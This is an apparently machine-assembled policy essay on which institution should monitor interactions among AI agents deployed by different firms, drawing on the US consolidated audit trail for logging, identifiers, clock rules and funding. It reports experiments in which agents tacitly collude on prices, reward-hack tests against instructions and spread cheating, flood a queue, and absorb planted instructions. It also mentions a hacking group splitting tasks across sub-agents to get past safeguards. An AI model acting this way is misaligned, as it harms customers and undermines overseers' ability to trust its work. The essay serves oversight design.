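# Which institution should watch interactions among AI agents deployed by different firms

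## Why no single firm can see how AI agents interact

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the result. This loop distinguishes an agent from a plain chatbot and lets it change course when something fails. The Brookings Institution's *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* found no consensus on what "agentic AI" means. Firms already use agents to write code, answer customers, set prices and negotiate with suppliers. As more firms do so, one firm's agents increasingly deal with another's, and some of the resulting harms can be seen only by looking at activity across firms.

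An agent's actions usually involve three companies. The provider develops the AI model and supplies access to it. The deployer uses the agent to act on its behalf. The platform operator runs the marketplace, exchange or registry where agents from several deployers interact. If a shoe retailer used an OpenAI model to set its prices on Amazon, OpenAI would be the provider, the retailer the deployer and Amazon the platform operator.

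A cross-deployer interaction is an exchange or mutual reaction between agents of different deployers, whether or not they send each other messages. For example, two pricing agents that never communicate still interact if each reads the other's public price and responds to it.

A monitoring mandate is a legal duty and power to collect records of such interactions, analyze them and act on them. Five kinds of institution could plausibly hold one. Providers could monitor the interactions, since many deployers' agents run on their models. Deployers could each monitor their own agents and pool what they find. Platform operators could monitor activity on their own platforms. Sector regulators, the authorities responsible for one industry or one kind of conduct (securities, banking, energy, competition), could extend their existing supervision. Or a legislature could give the job to a central AI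 office, a public body responsible for AI across industries, such as the EU AI Office.

### Three tiers of shared governance

How much any of these candidates could see depends on what rules the interacting agents share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organization Gradient Institute for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two agents.

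Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent in the system and can inspect, log and stop all of them. An internal IT help desk built from several agents is one example.

In federated governance, several organizations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may negotiate the rules, or a mediating company, such as an online marketplace, may set them. Each organization controls its own agents but cannot observe the others.

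In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure, and no one governs the whole environment. A deployer may not know who is responsible for the other agent, or even that the other party is an agent.

From the second tier on, a deployer can see everything its own agents do but has no view of the wider pattern they may be part of, a problem Reid and colleagues call a population-scale monitoring gap. On a marketplace, the operator is the natural party to fill this gap because it can combine data from all participants and look for patterns such as synchronized price moves. In the open tier, no platform sits between the participants, so by default there is "neither the vantage point nor the operator" to run the monitoring. Methods that might work there, such as statistical detection from partial data or monitoring shared among volunteers, are at an early stage. There is also no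 means of halting agents across several platforms at once.

This traffic still appears limited. Gradient Institute's interviews with industry in mid-2026 found mostly internal assistants and tightly controlled outward-facing agents, and firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. But some markets are further along. Major retailers run systems that adjust prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, and in January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorize an agent to complete purchases. For now, the case for a mandate rests more on experiments and older algorithms than on recorded damage by today's agents. Reid and colleagues argue for building the monitoring early anyway, because it becomes expensive or impossible to add once large agent populations are running.

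### Harms that appear only across firms

Testing each agent separately does not show whether a group of them is safe. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws this conclusion from real cases, including a hacking group that got past safeguards by splitting its campaign into pieces and giving them to different sub-agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Someone drafting a mandate would probably find it more useful to ask what each firm's own records would contain while the harm was under way.

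AI agents can coordinate prices without any agreement. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, a standard model in which sellers of the same good compete on price alone. All had the same wholesale cost, and each pursued its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. A monitor that only read messages would have caught the agreement on price floors but missed the later price matching. The market was small and simulated, but economists have found a similar effect with much older pricing software at German filling stations. Reid and colleagues also point out a problem with incentives: the deployer usually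 gains from this kind of failure, at its customers' expense.

Agents that share a model and a situation tend to do the same thing, even without a strategy. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. Repeating a request is reasonable for one agent, but when agents in another Anthropic experiment had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity, they flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

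Reid and colleagues describe a market version, in which one energy retailer cuts its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it at once. The retailer then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller. Each household's records would show an agent finding a better deal. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents did, since they will have different histories and run on different models. Any deployer would find it hard to judge how much more, because it ordinarily cannot find out which models its counterparties use.

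Errors can also cascade from agent to agent. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) describes a public experiment in its summary of the Gradient Institute report, which it commissioned. One agent invented a contact list, and a second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and been corrupted. They all stopped their work to recover it, even though humans repeatedly told them there had never been a list.

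Those agents at least shared a file system that someone could open. Between firms, an error can arise because the sender and recipient interpret a form field such as "deadline" differently, and both sides' records then look correct. Malicious instructions can spread between firms in a similarly hidden way. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, one risk assessment found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. If a firm's agent obeys one, the firm sees an odd API call or an unexplained "follow" in its own systems.

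The spread of misconduct is the best measured. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models, and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so any correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test and allowed agents to write "ABORT" and explain instead. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

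Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then placed them in teams with a shared file of teammates' submissions, which an automatic check labeled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

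Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. When an AI reviewer did the labeling, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Models differed widely. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The experiment closest to the cross-firm problem used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw only the previous round's code from six neighbors, and Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Someone with the history of a single agent would see a program that passed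 its tests, and only someone with a map of the network could see the cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor.

None of this involved separate firms. Vaid's agents all did programming tasks, most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating does not seem to need a planted example to spread. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a flaw in a proof checker by itself, and others then copied the trick from a shared library of accepted proofs. It seems fair to infer that cheating could also spread through a code repository or tool registry that rival firms use, since these are the same kind of channel as a team's shared file, but nobody has yet measured its spread between deployers with separate aims.

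### An invented example: twelve retailers

Suppose twelve retailers sell the same kitchen appliances on one online marketplace. Each has a pricing agent told to maximize the retailer's profit and obey the marketplace's rules. Seven of the agents run on provider X's model and five on provider Y's. Over three weeks, prices rise 18%, although the agents never message each other.

Any one retailer's log for those weeks contains rivals' public prices, its own recent sales and a long series of small price adjustments. An 18% rise over 21 days is about 0.8% a day. A typical entry would record that two competitors had raised their prices, that sales had held, and that the agent had raised its price too. The log contains no contact with a competitor and no instruction to coordinate. A compliance officer reading it would see an agent doing its job. The entries would look much the same if wholesale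 costs had risen for everyone.

The retailer can see from public prices that the whole market has become more expensive, but it cannot see why. It does not know its rivals' costs or what they told their agents, and it cannot know that seven of the twelve agents share a model. It also has little reason to ask, because margins are up. If the log includes the agent's written reasoning, it may contain a line about rivals matching every price cut and following most increases. Reid and colleagues hope that monitoring such reasoning would expose tacit collusion, and sometimes it might. But the line could equally be an accurate description of the market, and Vaid cautions that written reasoning can leave out what actually drove a model's behavior.

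The other parties each have different parts of the information. The marketplace operator has all twelve price histories, but it doesn't know the retailers' costs or, unless its terms require disclosure, the models behind the agents. Provider X has the model traffic of seven sellers, and provider Y has that of the other five. This is a second-tier case, with a platform in the middle. If the twelve retailers sold only through their own websites, there would be no marketplace operator with all their price histories.

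### Who holds a monitoring mandate in December 2026

No public body appears to have a mandate to monitor interactions among AI agents as such, though some bodies have mandates that cover part of them. In the United States, a database called the consolidated audit trail links orders and trades in stocks and listed options across all brokers and exchanges. It includes any orders from AI agents, but it does not cover other markets. A marketplace operator can monitor sellers under its terms of service but has no public duty to do so.

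Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) write in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of multi-agent interaction. The Code requires providers to mitigate those risks, which falls short of a duty to watch interactions between different providers' agents.

Practice matches the law here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that running agents are monitored mostly within individual systems, although standards for the data agents emit are beginning to appear. Incident reports do not fill this gap either. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts in academia and industry, concludes that many security incidents will stay hard to understand or reproduce unless reports capture delegation and interaction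 between agents.

The most direct attempt to set an agenda came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. Its memo grew out of a workshop of 40 experts that it held with the Brookings Institution in Paris. As the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarized it on September 2, 2026, current governance and risk frameworks are not equipped for risks that arise between different actors' systems, and work is needed in five areas:

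- **Identify:** standard agent IDs and model registries, so that actions can be traced to someone accountable.
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave among other agents, including for conflict, collusion and adversarial influence.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the systems it watches.
- **Report:** ways to identify and report incidents before they grow into systemic failures.
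- **Incentivise:** liability, insurance and procurement rules that reward responsible behavior.

The monitoring item nearly describes the mandate but does not name who would hold it. The foundation's announcement of a follow-up seminar on September 10, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still listed as an open question "which actors should be responsible" for developing, implementing and overseeing such measures.

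## What to record and how to link records from different firms

The consolidated audit trail (CAT), the US database of stock and options orders, is probably the closest existing model for a shared record of what different firms' agents do. The main argument for it was the effort regulators needed to reconstruct the crash of May 6, 2010. That afternoon, US stock indices fell about 5% in five minutes and then recovered. More than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds lost over 60% of their price, and some shares that had just traded at $30 or more sold for a penny. Regulators took almost five months to work out the order of events.

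### Why the reconstruction took five months

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US stock and options markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs published preliminary findings on May 18 and final ones on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In May they could describe the fall but not explain it. Many traders suspected that professional buyers had suddenly withdrawn from the stock market. To check this, SEC staff needed the order book (the list of unfilled buy and sell orders) for thousands of stocks at each moment of the afternoon.

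The SEC (2012) describes the attempt in its release on Rule 613, which required the CAT. Staff could join the existing records well enough to show trading in a particular stock, but they could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources into sequence. They then used order-book data from the four exchanges that could supply it, which gave them more than 5.3 billion records covering an estimated 90% of the day's activity. The CFTC had finished a second-by-second analysis of the main stock-index futures contract by early July. Investigators needed both the stock data and the futures analysis to establish that buyers had disappeared from the futures market before they disappeared from the stock market.

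Regulators had several audit trails in 2010, and each had gaps. "Electronic blue sheets", a system for requesting brokers' records, covered only completed trades and usually gave the date but not the time. The main trail for brokers' orders left out activity on the exchanges, market makers' own orders, and options. Exchanges' trails generally identified the broker but not the customer, and the same customer could appear under different names at different brokers. When the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers on the industry's behalf, tried to join the brokers' trail to exchange records, about 2% of the orders sent to exchanges did not match. If one broker reported sending an order and another never reported receiving it, neither firm corrected the mismatch.

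Commenters still disagree about whether all this justified a new database. CAT LLC's *Comment Letter on Concept Release* (2026), written for the exchanges and FINRA, cites the SEC's conclusion that nobody could fully analyze the crash with the old trails. The Cato Institute (2026), which wants the SEC to eliminate the CAT, answers that regulators reconstructed the crash without it. Cato is right, but the reconstruction was slow and missed a tenth of the activity. An investigator of AI agents would start from a worse position. Brokers and exchanges in 2010 already had legal duties to keep order records, while most firms that deploy agents have no comparable duty to record dealings with other firms' agents.

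### How the consolidated audit trail works

The SEC adopted Rule 613, its consolidated audit trail rule, in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete in July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Brokers and exchanges report to the system. A firm files a record each time it originates an order, receives one from a customer or another firm, sends one to another firm, or changes, cancels or executes one. Each record identifies the order and the firm and gives the time and terms. When an order moves between firms, the record also identifies the other firm.

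The SEC first proposed that every order keep one identifier throughout. The final rule let firms use their own numbers, provided that the central database could link them afterwards. The database links them using what the plan calls a daisy chain. Suppose a broker records an order as A1 and sends it to a second broker, which records it as B7 and sends it to an exchange, which records it as X3. The first broker's "sent" record and the second broker's "received" record share a routing number, so the database can link A1 to B7. It links B7 to X3 the same way, then gives all three records a single CAT-Order-ID. The database also has to link records when a broker splits one order into several or combines several customers' orders into one.

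Firms report by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the day after the trade. FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, returns error messages by noon. Regulators can see raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day, firms must send corrections by 8 a.m. on the third, and regulators get corrected, linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth. The SEC originally proposed real-time reporting but dropped it. The schedule suits an investigation but is far too slow to stop anything as it happens.

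Corrections matter most where an order passes between firms. FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) reports an initial error rate of 1.76% on March 2 for options orders received from other firms, which corrections cut to 0.02%. For stocks, the initial error rate on orders received from other firms was higher than the rate on links inside a single firm on every trading day from March 2 to 12, and usually more than ten times as high. Many other errors are late files. On February 17, 648 million of the 650 million faulty stock records had arrived late.

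Brokers alone filed between 100 billion and 135 billion records a day in the first half of March. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) reports 154 trillion events for 2024, or roughly 610 billion per trading day, compared with the 58 billion forecast in the 2016 plan. FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) for August reports July error rates of 0.09% for stocks and 0.05% for options, down from the March rates of 0.46% and 0.14% in its April newsletter. At March's volumes, a 0.09% error rate would still mean about 80 million faulty stock records a day.

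Identifiers can link the events in one order's life, but the CAT relies on clocks to establish which of two unrelated orders came first. Brokers must keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official time kept by NIST, the US standards agency. The tolerance is one second for clocks that record only manual events, such as an order taken by telephone. Firms certify their clocks every year and report deviations to FINRA CAT.

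### A record for agent events

No regulator has adopted an equivalent record for AI agents. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, call for a shared format that would cover the model an agent called, the tools it used and the data it accessed. That would describe each agent's own work. To link firms, the format would also need most of what the CAT collects:

| What the CAT records | What an agent record would hold |
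|---|---|
| Customer and broker | Agent identifier, tied to a legally accountable deployer |
| Firm originates or receives an order | Deployer gives the agent a task and sets limits, such as a budget |
| Firm sends an order; another firm receives it | Agent passes a task, request or offer to another agent; the other agent receives it |
| Firm changes or cancels an order | Agent revises or withdraws an offer or request |
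| Firm executes an order | Agent does something with an outside effect: pays, buys, publishes a price, edits a shared file |
| Time, from a synchronized clock | The same |
| No counterpart | The outside information the agent acted on, such as a rival's price |
| No counterpart | Versions of the model and of the software around it |

The row for outside information is the biggest departure from the CAT. A daisy chain follows an order as it passes from firm to firm. When one trader sees another's price and reacts, nothing passes between them, so an analyst has to infer the reaction from timing. The twelve retailers' agents only react in this way. If every published price carried an event number, and every pricing agent logged the number of the price it was acting on, an analyst could see what information each agent had used. This would not prove that a rival's price caused an agent to raise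 its own, since it might have done so anyway.

Delegated tasks need something closer to the daisy chain. An agent may split a task among other agents, some run by other firms, and each piece would have to carry the original task's number. Even experienced firms can't always link related records. FINRA CAT scheduled new codes for June 2026 to cover options orders where a broker's own systems don't link the client's order to the order the broker sent to market to fill it. Agent records would need a similar code for missing links, because firms would otherwise be tempted to guess.

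A model's name is also not enough to identify what produced an action. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a harness (the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and returns the results) and a scaffold of tools, memory and other modules. Changing any of these can change how the agent behaves. The harness is the natural place to write the record because every action goes through it, but the deployer would need the provider to state the exact model version with each response.

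The main objection to detailed logging is the volume of data. Srikumar and Nguyen argue, for example, that if a bank whose agents sign up new clients logged every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with other agents, storage and processing would become impractical. They recommend logging in less detail and monitoring risky uses more heavily, citing computer-network monitoring, where firms may log one packet in a thousand.

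Random sampling would make it nearly impossible to link records from different firms. If two firms each kept a random thousandth of their records, they would both keep their side of a given exchange only one time in a million. To keep the same chains, firms would have to sample by a shared number, such as by keeping every task whose number ends in 000. A simpler rule would be to record every action with an outside effect, together with the information behind it, and leave out the agent's internal steps. That could still be a lot of data. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files, running code or making transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

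### Who stands behind an agent identifier

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan proposes identifiers that let people and programs know when they are dealing with an agent. For example, when an agent makes a payment, the company running it could send the bank a unique ID and a note that the agent has met certain security standards.

An ID alone is easy to copy, and two technical schemes help with that. Under Web Bot Auth, which engineers have been developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, an automated program signs its web requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the program's operator publishes. This identifies the operator, but if one company runs agents for thousands of deployers, the signature does not show which one an agent is working for. Verifiable credentials, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium, could supply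 that information. A business registry or bank could sign a statement that a particular agent acts for Retailer A and may spend up to $5,000 per order, and anyone with the issuer's public key could check it. Neither scheme records what the agent then does. Reid and colleagues still list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

Voluntary adoption would leave larger gaps than the participation rate suggests. If nine of the twelve retailers joined a shared record, it would include 75% of the firms but both members of only 36 of the 66 possible pairs, or 55%. The three absent firms probably wouldn't be random either, since a retailer with something to hide has the most reason to stay out.

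Chan sees a similar weakness with people who run agents on their own hardware, since they may not bother with identifiers or logs. One remedy is to require identification for access, as when a bank demands a digital signature from any agent using its services. This works wherever someone controls access. But Chan acknowledges that if valuable services admit only agents from approved companies, users may get stuck with agents that serve them badly.

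Compulsory identifiers would still fail if one firm could hold many that looked unrelated. Suppose Retailer A runs four shops under different names, each with its own agent identifier. If A raised prices at all four, an analyst would see four sellers moving together and might suspect collusion, although a single firm had set the prices. A could also divide questionable conduct among the four agents so that none stood out. The SEC similarly said that without a consistent customer identifier, even the most sophisticated query could not detect schemes that use accounts at several brokers.

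The CAT derives a customer's code from a tax number, without storing the number itself, so that the same person gets the same code at every broker. The SEC has acknowledged that a foreign customer who gives different government IDs to different brokers may end up with several codes. Deployers could create agents far more easily than investors can open brokerage accounts, so a register of agents would have to tie each agent to a legal entity, and preferably to the corporate group that owns that entity.

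### Linking the twelve retailers' logs

Suppose the twelve retailers now sell only through their own websites. Three of them change the price of the same kettle within a few seconds. The increase is 0.8%, about one day's share of the 18% rise. Each retailer keeps its own log in its own format:

| Log | Time on the retailer's clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer A | 14:03:10.2 | Raise item 5512 from $40.00 to $40.32 |
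| Retailer B | 14:03:11.4 | Kettle K-20: match competitor, $40.32 |
| Retailer C | 14:03:12.3 | SKU 88-107, new price 40.32 |

Someone holding all three logs would still have to discover that 5512, K-20 and 88-107 are the same kettle, and which competitor B meant. With common product codes, agent identifiers and event numbers, the entries join into one history:

| Time | Event | Deployer | Provider of the model | New price | Price acted on |
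|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10.2 | A-771 | Retailer A | X | $40.32 | None |
| 14:03:11.4 | B-208 | Retailer B | Y | $40.32 | A-771 |
| 14:03:12.3 | C-519 | Retailer C | X | $40.32 | B-208 |

A raised its price, B followed 1.2 seconds later, and C followed B. One such sequence means very little, but with three weeks of them, an analyst could test whether A usually raises its price first and whether agents on provider X's model follow one another faster than other agents do. Rising wholesale costs could still explain the increases.

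Now suppose B's clock runs two seconds slow, and the retailers record price changes without noting which price they acted on:

| Time in the joined record | Deployer | True time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:09.4 | Retailer B | 14:03:11.4 |
| 14:03:10.2 | Retailer A | 14:03:10.2 |
| 14:03:12.3 | Retailer C | 14:03:12.3 |

B now appears to have started the increase, so an authority would question the wrong firm first. Collecting more data would not fix this, because the slow clock makes all of B's timestamps too early. Throughout the three weeks, B would seem to lead every time it followed A within two seconds.

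The example also suggests that agents would need the CAT's 50-millisecond tolerance rather than its one-second tolerance. Two clocks that are each within one second of official time can disagree by two seconds, which is enough to reverse A and B. With the 50-millisecond tolerance, they can disagree by at most a tenth of a second, which would preserve this sequence.

Logging the price an agent acted on gives a second check on the clocks. Event B-208 cites A-771 but has an earlier timestamp. No agent can respond to a price that does not exist yet, so an analyst would know that one of the clocks was wrong. This check depends on B logging its inputs honestly.

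### Where agents differ from stock orders

A stock order has fixed fields for the security, quantity and price, and it goes to a broker or exchange that also has to report it. Two agents may instead negotiate in ordinary sentences, over email or chat, and agree on something that doesn't fit a standard set of fields.

The CAT itself captures this sort of bargaining poorly. The SEC has excused brokers and market makers until July 31, 2030, from reporting what they say aloud on exchange floors. According to FINRA CAT, from December 14, 2026, firms will also stop reporting electronic replies to requests for quotes if the replies are "not immediately actionable" because they need a further step before a trade. The same omission could be serious for agents, because a record limited to binding offers and sales would have missed the price floors that Anthropic's test agents agreed on by private message.

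A partial answer is to share a record of each message but leave its text with the deployer. The shared record would hold the sender, recipient, time and message number, plus a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. Matching hashes from both firms would confirm that they had exchanged the same text, and an authority could later ask either of them for it. Chan similarly suggests that it may be enough to know that an agent used a tool, without knowing the exact inputs and outputs. From the shared record, an analyst could notice that two rivals' agents had exchanged forty messages in the hour before a price rise. But nobody could search all the messages for price-fixing, so the method would miss an agreement that left no suspicious pattern of contact or prices.

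The lack of a venue is harder to work around. If a broker fails to report an order it received, the CAT still has the sender's record, and FINRA CAT can ask about the missing one. On the open internet, a missing second record might mean that the counterparty was a person, an agent from another country, an unregistered agent or a firm with a broken logger. Some trading firms want to end double reporting of orders sent to exchanges, and the SEC has asked for comment on the idea. They may be right about those orders, since the exchange keeps a good record anyway, but when two agents interact with no platform between them, the second report is the only way to check the first.

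### What firms could record now

For agents that trade US stocks and listed options, regulators could add fields to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for the agent identifier and model version, and reuse the CAT's reporting dates, links and clock rules.

Marketplaces, banks, payment networks and shared code or tool registries are the next easiest cases. Each controls access, so it can refuse agents without an identifier, and it can timestamp every event with a single clock. Most of these operators already log purchases, payments, price changes or file edits in fixed formats. They would mainly need to add who deployed the agent and, where the deployer can supply it, what the agent was acting on. Firms whose agents regularly deal with known suppliers without a platform could agree by contract to exchange event numbers and synchronize their clocks.

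One observer could collect all twelve retailers' prices from their public websites without their cooperation. Timing every price with the observer's own clock would remove the problem of B's slow clock. The observer would have to check very often, because checking once a minute would not show that A changed its price 1.2 seconds before B. It still could not see which models the agents used or which prices they had read.

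Free-text negotiation between agents that meet on the open internet mostly can't be monitored for now, because a deployer can log only its own half of the conversation.

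## Who should own the record and pay for it

The SEC uses the CAT, but the self-regulatory organizations (SROs) own it jointly. These are the exchanges and FINRA, which write and enforce rules for their members under SEC supervision. Rule 613 required the SROs to build the database, and brokers pay most of the cost. The SROs produced a working record, but years late and at more than four times the expected annual cost. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking the database over. If a legislature asked AI companies to run a shared record of agents, it would be choosing roughly the arrangement that the SEC now proposes to replace.

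### How the industry came to own the database

The SEC proposed Rule 613 three weeks after the crash of May 2010 (Gensler, 2023) but didn't approve the SROs' detailed plan until 2016. The SROs hired Thesys Technologies to build the database, dropped it in early 2019 after missed deadlines, and gave the work to FINRA, which set up a subsidiary called FINRA CAT. Large brokers were supposed to start reporting in November 2018 but didn't start until June 2020.

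To discourage further delay, the SEC set four deadlines in May 2020, with missed deadlines reducing the amount the SROs could recover from brokers, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). There was no cap on spending until March 2026.

### Why nobody had a strong reason to limit the cost

Each SRO owns an equal share of CAT LLC, the company behind the database, and has one vote on its operating committee. But most exchanges belong to a few corporate groups. FINRA told the SEC that four groups held 21 of the 27 votes. The biggest decisions need two-thirds, or 18 votes, so those four groups could pass anything they agreed on even if everyone else objected. The exchanges had some reason to save money, since they paid the early bills themselves, but they expected to recover much of what they spent from brokers.

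FINRA CAT works under contract to the SROs. It can look for cheaper ways to store and process the data, but it can't decide to collect less.

Brokers have no vote on the operating committee, even though they pay. They have seats on an advisory committee, but the operating committee can ignore its advice and exclude its members from closed sessions. The SEC could not easily give brokers a vote, because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that the law lets only SROs vote on such an operating committee.

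The SEC sets the CAT's requirements and uses its data, but doesn't pay for it out of its own budget. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* concludes that the agency "has no incentive to control what it costs." SIFMA is a trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, so it represents the firms that pay. Its basic complaint seems right, though "no incentive" goes a little far, since the SEC has faced lawsuits and political pressure over the cost.

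In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. In an order issued on March 27, the SEC (2026) attributed the overrun largely to growth in trading activity. The figures support this, because the CAT took in more than ten times as many records in 2024 as the 2016 plan expected. The 2016 estimate works out at $3.82 per million records at the expected volume, and the first 2025 budget works out at about $1.62 per million at the actual 2024 volume.

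Cloud computing fees followed the same pattern. They were $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024, while the volume of data grew 41%. Engineers became more efficient, but the growth in data offset the savings.

Much of that growth was in options quotes, the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell. On the public feed, the median number of these quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. CAT LLC could propose cheaper ways to handle them, but it needed the SEC's permission to adopt them. The SEC allowed simpler processing and storage in December 2024, and CAT LLC now expects to save about $30 million in the first year, up from an estimate of $20 million.

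The budget then fell quickly. The SROs cut the 2025 figure to $228 million in May and $188 million in November, then approved $156 million for 2026. SIFMA puts the 2026 budget at about $147 million as of March. The March 27 order lets the SROs delete data older than three years, relaxes processing deadlines and ends several reporting requirements. CAT LLC expected the order to save $55 million to $73 million a year, while the SEC (2026) announced savings of $50 million to $70 million compared with the 2025 budget. Part of the order repeats relief the SEC had granted in September 2025.

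Some of these savings have drawbacks. An investigator who wants four-year-old data may no longer find it. But regulators gave up this much in little more than a year, so they could probably have given up some of it sooner.

Brokers also resisted one set of savings. CAT LLC first drafted a larger package worth $70 million to $90 million a year, but shelved it after two industry groups, including SIFMA, and members of the advisory committee said that parts of it would raise brokers' own compliance costs. The objection was reasonable, because cutting the database's budget can move work to the firms that report to it. An estimate of what a shared record costs should include both the database's budget and the reporting firms' compliance costs.

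### The dispute over who pays

The 2016 plan would have charged trading venues by market share and brokers mainly by the number of messages they generate. The SROs then spent years proposing, withdrawing and refiling other versions. In 2023 the SEC approved a fee on completed trades, split equally among the SROs, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) quotes SIFMA's complaint that brokers would bear over 80% of the cost. The formula assigns them two-thirds, so SIFMA presumably counted charges that the SROs would pass on.

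A fee on trades also has little to do with what causes the database's costs. A firm that revises its quotes thousands of times for every trade adds all those revisions to the database but pays only for the trade. In its April 2026 request for comments, the SEC asked whether fees should be based on message traffic instead, and whether firms that report late should pay for the extra processing they cause.

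The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the 2023 fee order in court. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck it down on July 25, 2025. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the database intact.

According to the SEC, the court accepted the split into thirds but found that the agency had not justified letting the SROs pass their third on to brokers and had not used the CAT's actual costs in its economic analysis. Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* puts more weight on the first fault, saying that the order let SROs shift the whole cost to brokers and their customers, contrary to the original funding principles. On a budget of $156 million, the formula would charge brokers $104 million, but they would pay the full $156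 million if the SROs passed on their entire third.

CAT LLC lost its income because of flaws in a fee order, even though regulators were using its database every day. It stopped sending monthly bills in November 2025 and paid its expenses from a reserve of earlier fees. It warned the SEC that the SROs might not lend it money when the reserve ran out, and that its survival was in doubt.

On March 16, 2026, the SEC approved a revised funding model. It keeps the split into thirds but bars SROs from creating a new fee to pass their share directly to brokers. SROs can still recover the money indirectly by raising existing fees, subject to SEC review. The model is temporary, and nobody may bill brokers for the CAT after March 31, 2028.

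FINRA (2026) then filed to charge brokers for May through December. The same two opponents had already sued again, as the American Securities Association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order* announced. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the lawsuit and a request to suspend the order.

The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) argues that Congress never authorized the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and that its fees amount to a tax no legislature passed. The SEC says existing securities law gives it the authority. A new record of AI agents could avoid this dispute if the statute creating it also specified who pays.

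### The SEC's proposal to take over

The April request for comments covered nearly everything about the CAT, including whether to abolish it, and drew hundreds of comments. In an August letter to the operating committee, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said one theme in the comments was that investors and market participants wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for running and funding the system. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, told staff to look for ways to fund the CAT, draft a rule to replace Rule 613, and work out what resources the SEC would need. The letter said the transition would probably not finish until late 2027.

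The SEC issued the proposal on November 20. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the proposal would rescind Rule 613 and create a new Rule 17a-26, under which SROs and brokers would report substantially the same data to the SEC or its designee. Comments are due January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

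| | Current arrangement | SEC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The SROs, through CAT LLC | The SEC |
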